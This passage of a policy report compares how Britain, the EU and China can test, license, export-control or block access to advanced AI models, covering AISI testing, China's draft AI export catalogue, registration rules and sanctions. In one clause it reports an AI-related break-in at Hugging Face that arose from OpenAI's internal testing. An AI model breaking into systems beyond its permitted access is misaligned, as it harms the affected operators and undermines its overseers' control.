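For most other dangers, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power to demand a model. It has still obtained unusually deep access, and has tested OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards. Developers may be more open with AISI partly because it cannot fine them. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. But if a developer refused to cooperate, AISI could test its closed model only as an ordinary customer, with all the safeguards on.

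### How China controls exports

The Export Control Law of 2020, one of China's two main sets of export rules, covers dual-use goods, technology and services. It has a catch-all clause for unlisted items, and it applies when a Chinese company or citizen gives a controlled item to a foreigner, even inside China. The government uses this law often. In June 2026, for example, the commerce ministry added 20 Japanese organisations to a control list because it considered them to be strengthening Japan's military (MOFCOM, 2026).

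China's technology export catalogue, issued under the Foreign Trade Law, bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. In 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue. The addition gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export controls. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The distinction is sensible because defenders also need to find flaws, but a model good at one task may well be good at the other. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*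 (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could need a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The ministry explained how this would affect ordinary business in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer statement:

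- **Online use from abroad** would fall outside the controls, whether through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model itself was on the restricted list.
- **Installing a restricted model on foreign servers** would need a licence. A company using its own overseas cloud could get one automatically.
- **Releasing a restricted technology as open source** would also qualify for an automatic licence. Technology that was already public would be exempt.

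Under the last rule, China would treat a new open release of a restricted model as an export and approve it almost immediately, whereas BIS does not regulate the export of published weights at all. If Beijing wanted to keep a leading open model in the country, it could stop granting automatic approval. American officials would first have to rewrite their exclusion for published technology. Since several of the best open models are Chinese, an end to automatic approval could affect what people everywhere can download.

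The consultation closed on November 15. In the meantime, companies must register before they export a listed technology, for example by licensing it to a foreign user or selling it to a foreign buyer. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them abroad. That was six days after the rule took effect, so registration has not been a serious obstacle for well-known companies.

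### Registration and real names in China

China's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment and then register any generative AI service they offer to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion. The official standard for the assessment focuses on a model's output, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only for internal research, so they would not have applied to an accident like OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which came from internal testing.

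Other Chinese rules require providers of AI-generated content to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number. Chinese phone companies must check a customer's identity, so the police can usually trace an account to a person after a crime. But identity checks don't show whether a user is competent or trustworthy, which Anthropic and OpenAI try to find out when they vet security researchers.

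China's Criminal Law punishes hacking and damaging computer systems. It also punishes providing programs specially made for breaking into computers, or any program that the provider knows the recipient will use for that crime. Providing such tools normally carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases.

China still has no single national law on AI. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a "basic" and comprehensive one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. The announcement did not include a draft, and TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* had reported a similar promise from the same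 agency in July.

### Can officials stop a foreigner from using a closed model?

Suppose a company runs a closed model on servers in its home country, and a translation firm in Turkey pays to use it over the internet without receiving the weights. The US Commerce Department blocked customers like this in June 2026, although BIS's earlier advice suggested that such use was not an export.

A French developer could serve the firm without a licence because Annex I does not list model weights. If it did, the phrase "making available" might cover some online services. If the customer worked for a missile programme, a French official could invoke the catch-all clause to require a licence, and the developer could object that the customer was only using the model and had not received it. The regulation also covers technical assistance, including advice given electronically, if it relates to a listed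 item and a dangerous use. A model's instructions for operating a controlled machine could arguably count as such assistance.

Sanctions are a clearer basis for blocking access than export controls. In October 2025 the EU barred European companies from providing the Russian government and companies established in Russia with certain AI services, including access to models. Officials don't have to show that the software left Europe, because the ban covers the service itself.

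British law leads to much the same result. The Turkish firm needs no licence. Ministers can use end-use controls against weapons programmes, and the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 to ban services to particular people or countries. They could block every foreign customer, as the June order did, only on grounds that covered allies as well as adversaries.

China's commerce ministry has given the most direct answer, saying that the new catalogue would not restrict online use. However, the Export Control Law also covers services, so officials might still be able to block a customer that threatened national security. They may not need a law at all, because a Chinese company would find a request to limit foreign access very hard to refuse, whatever the catalogue allowed. Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about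 possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### Having a power and using it

China's published answer on online use gives companies more warning than Anthropic got from a private letter on a Friday evening. But it gives them less security than it seems to, because the ministry can change the catalogue and a company would be unlikely to win a court case against the ministry. A European developer has less certainty about what "making available" means, but it can challenge the Commission or a national authority in an independent court.

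British and European testing also shows that a statute does not guarantee better information. AISI has published detailed results from tests that companies allowed. The AI Office has a legal right to inspect models, but it has had enforcement powers for only four months. The AI Office would have the advantage in a dispute. If a developer refused to fix a model that could attack hospitals, the Commission could fine the company and order the model off the European market, while AISI could only publish a warning.
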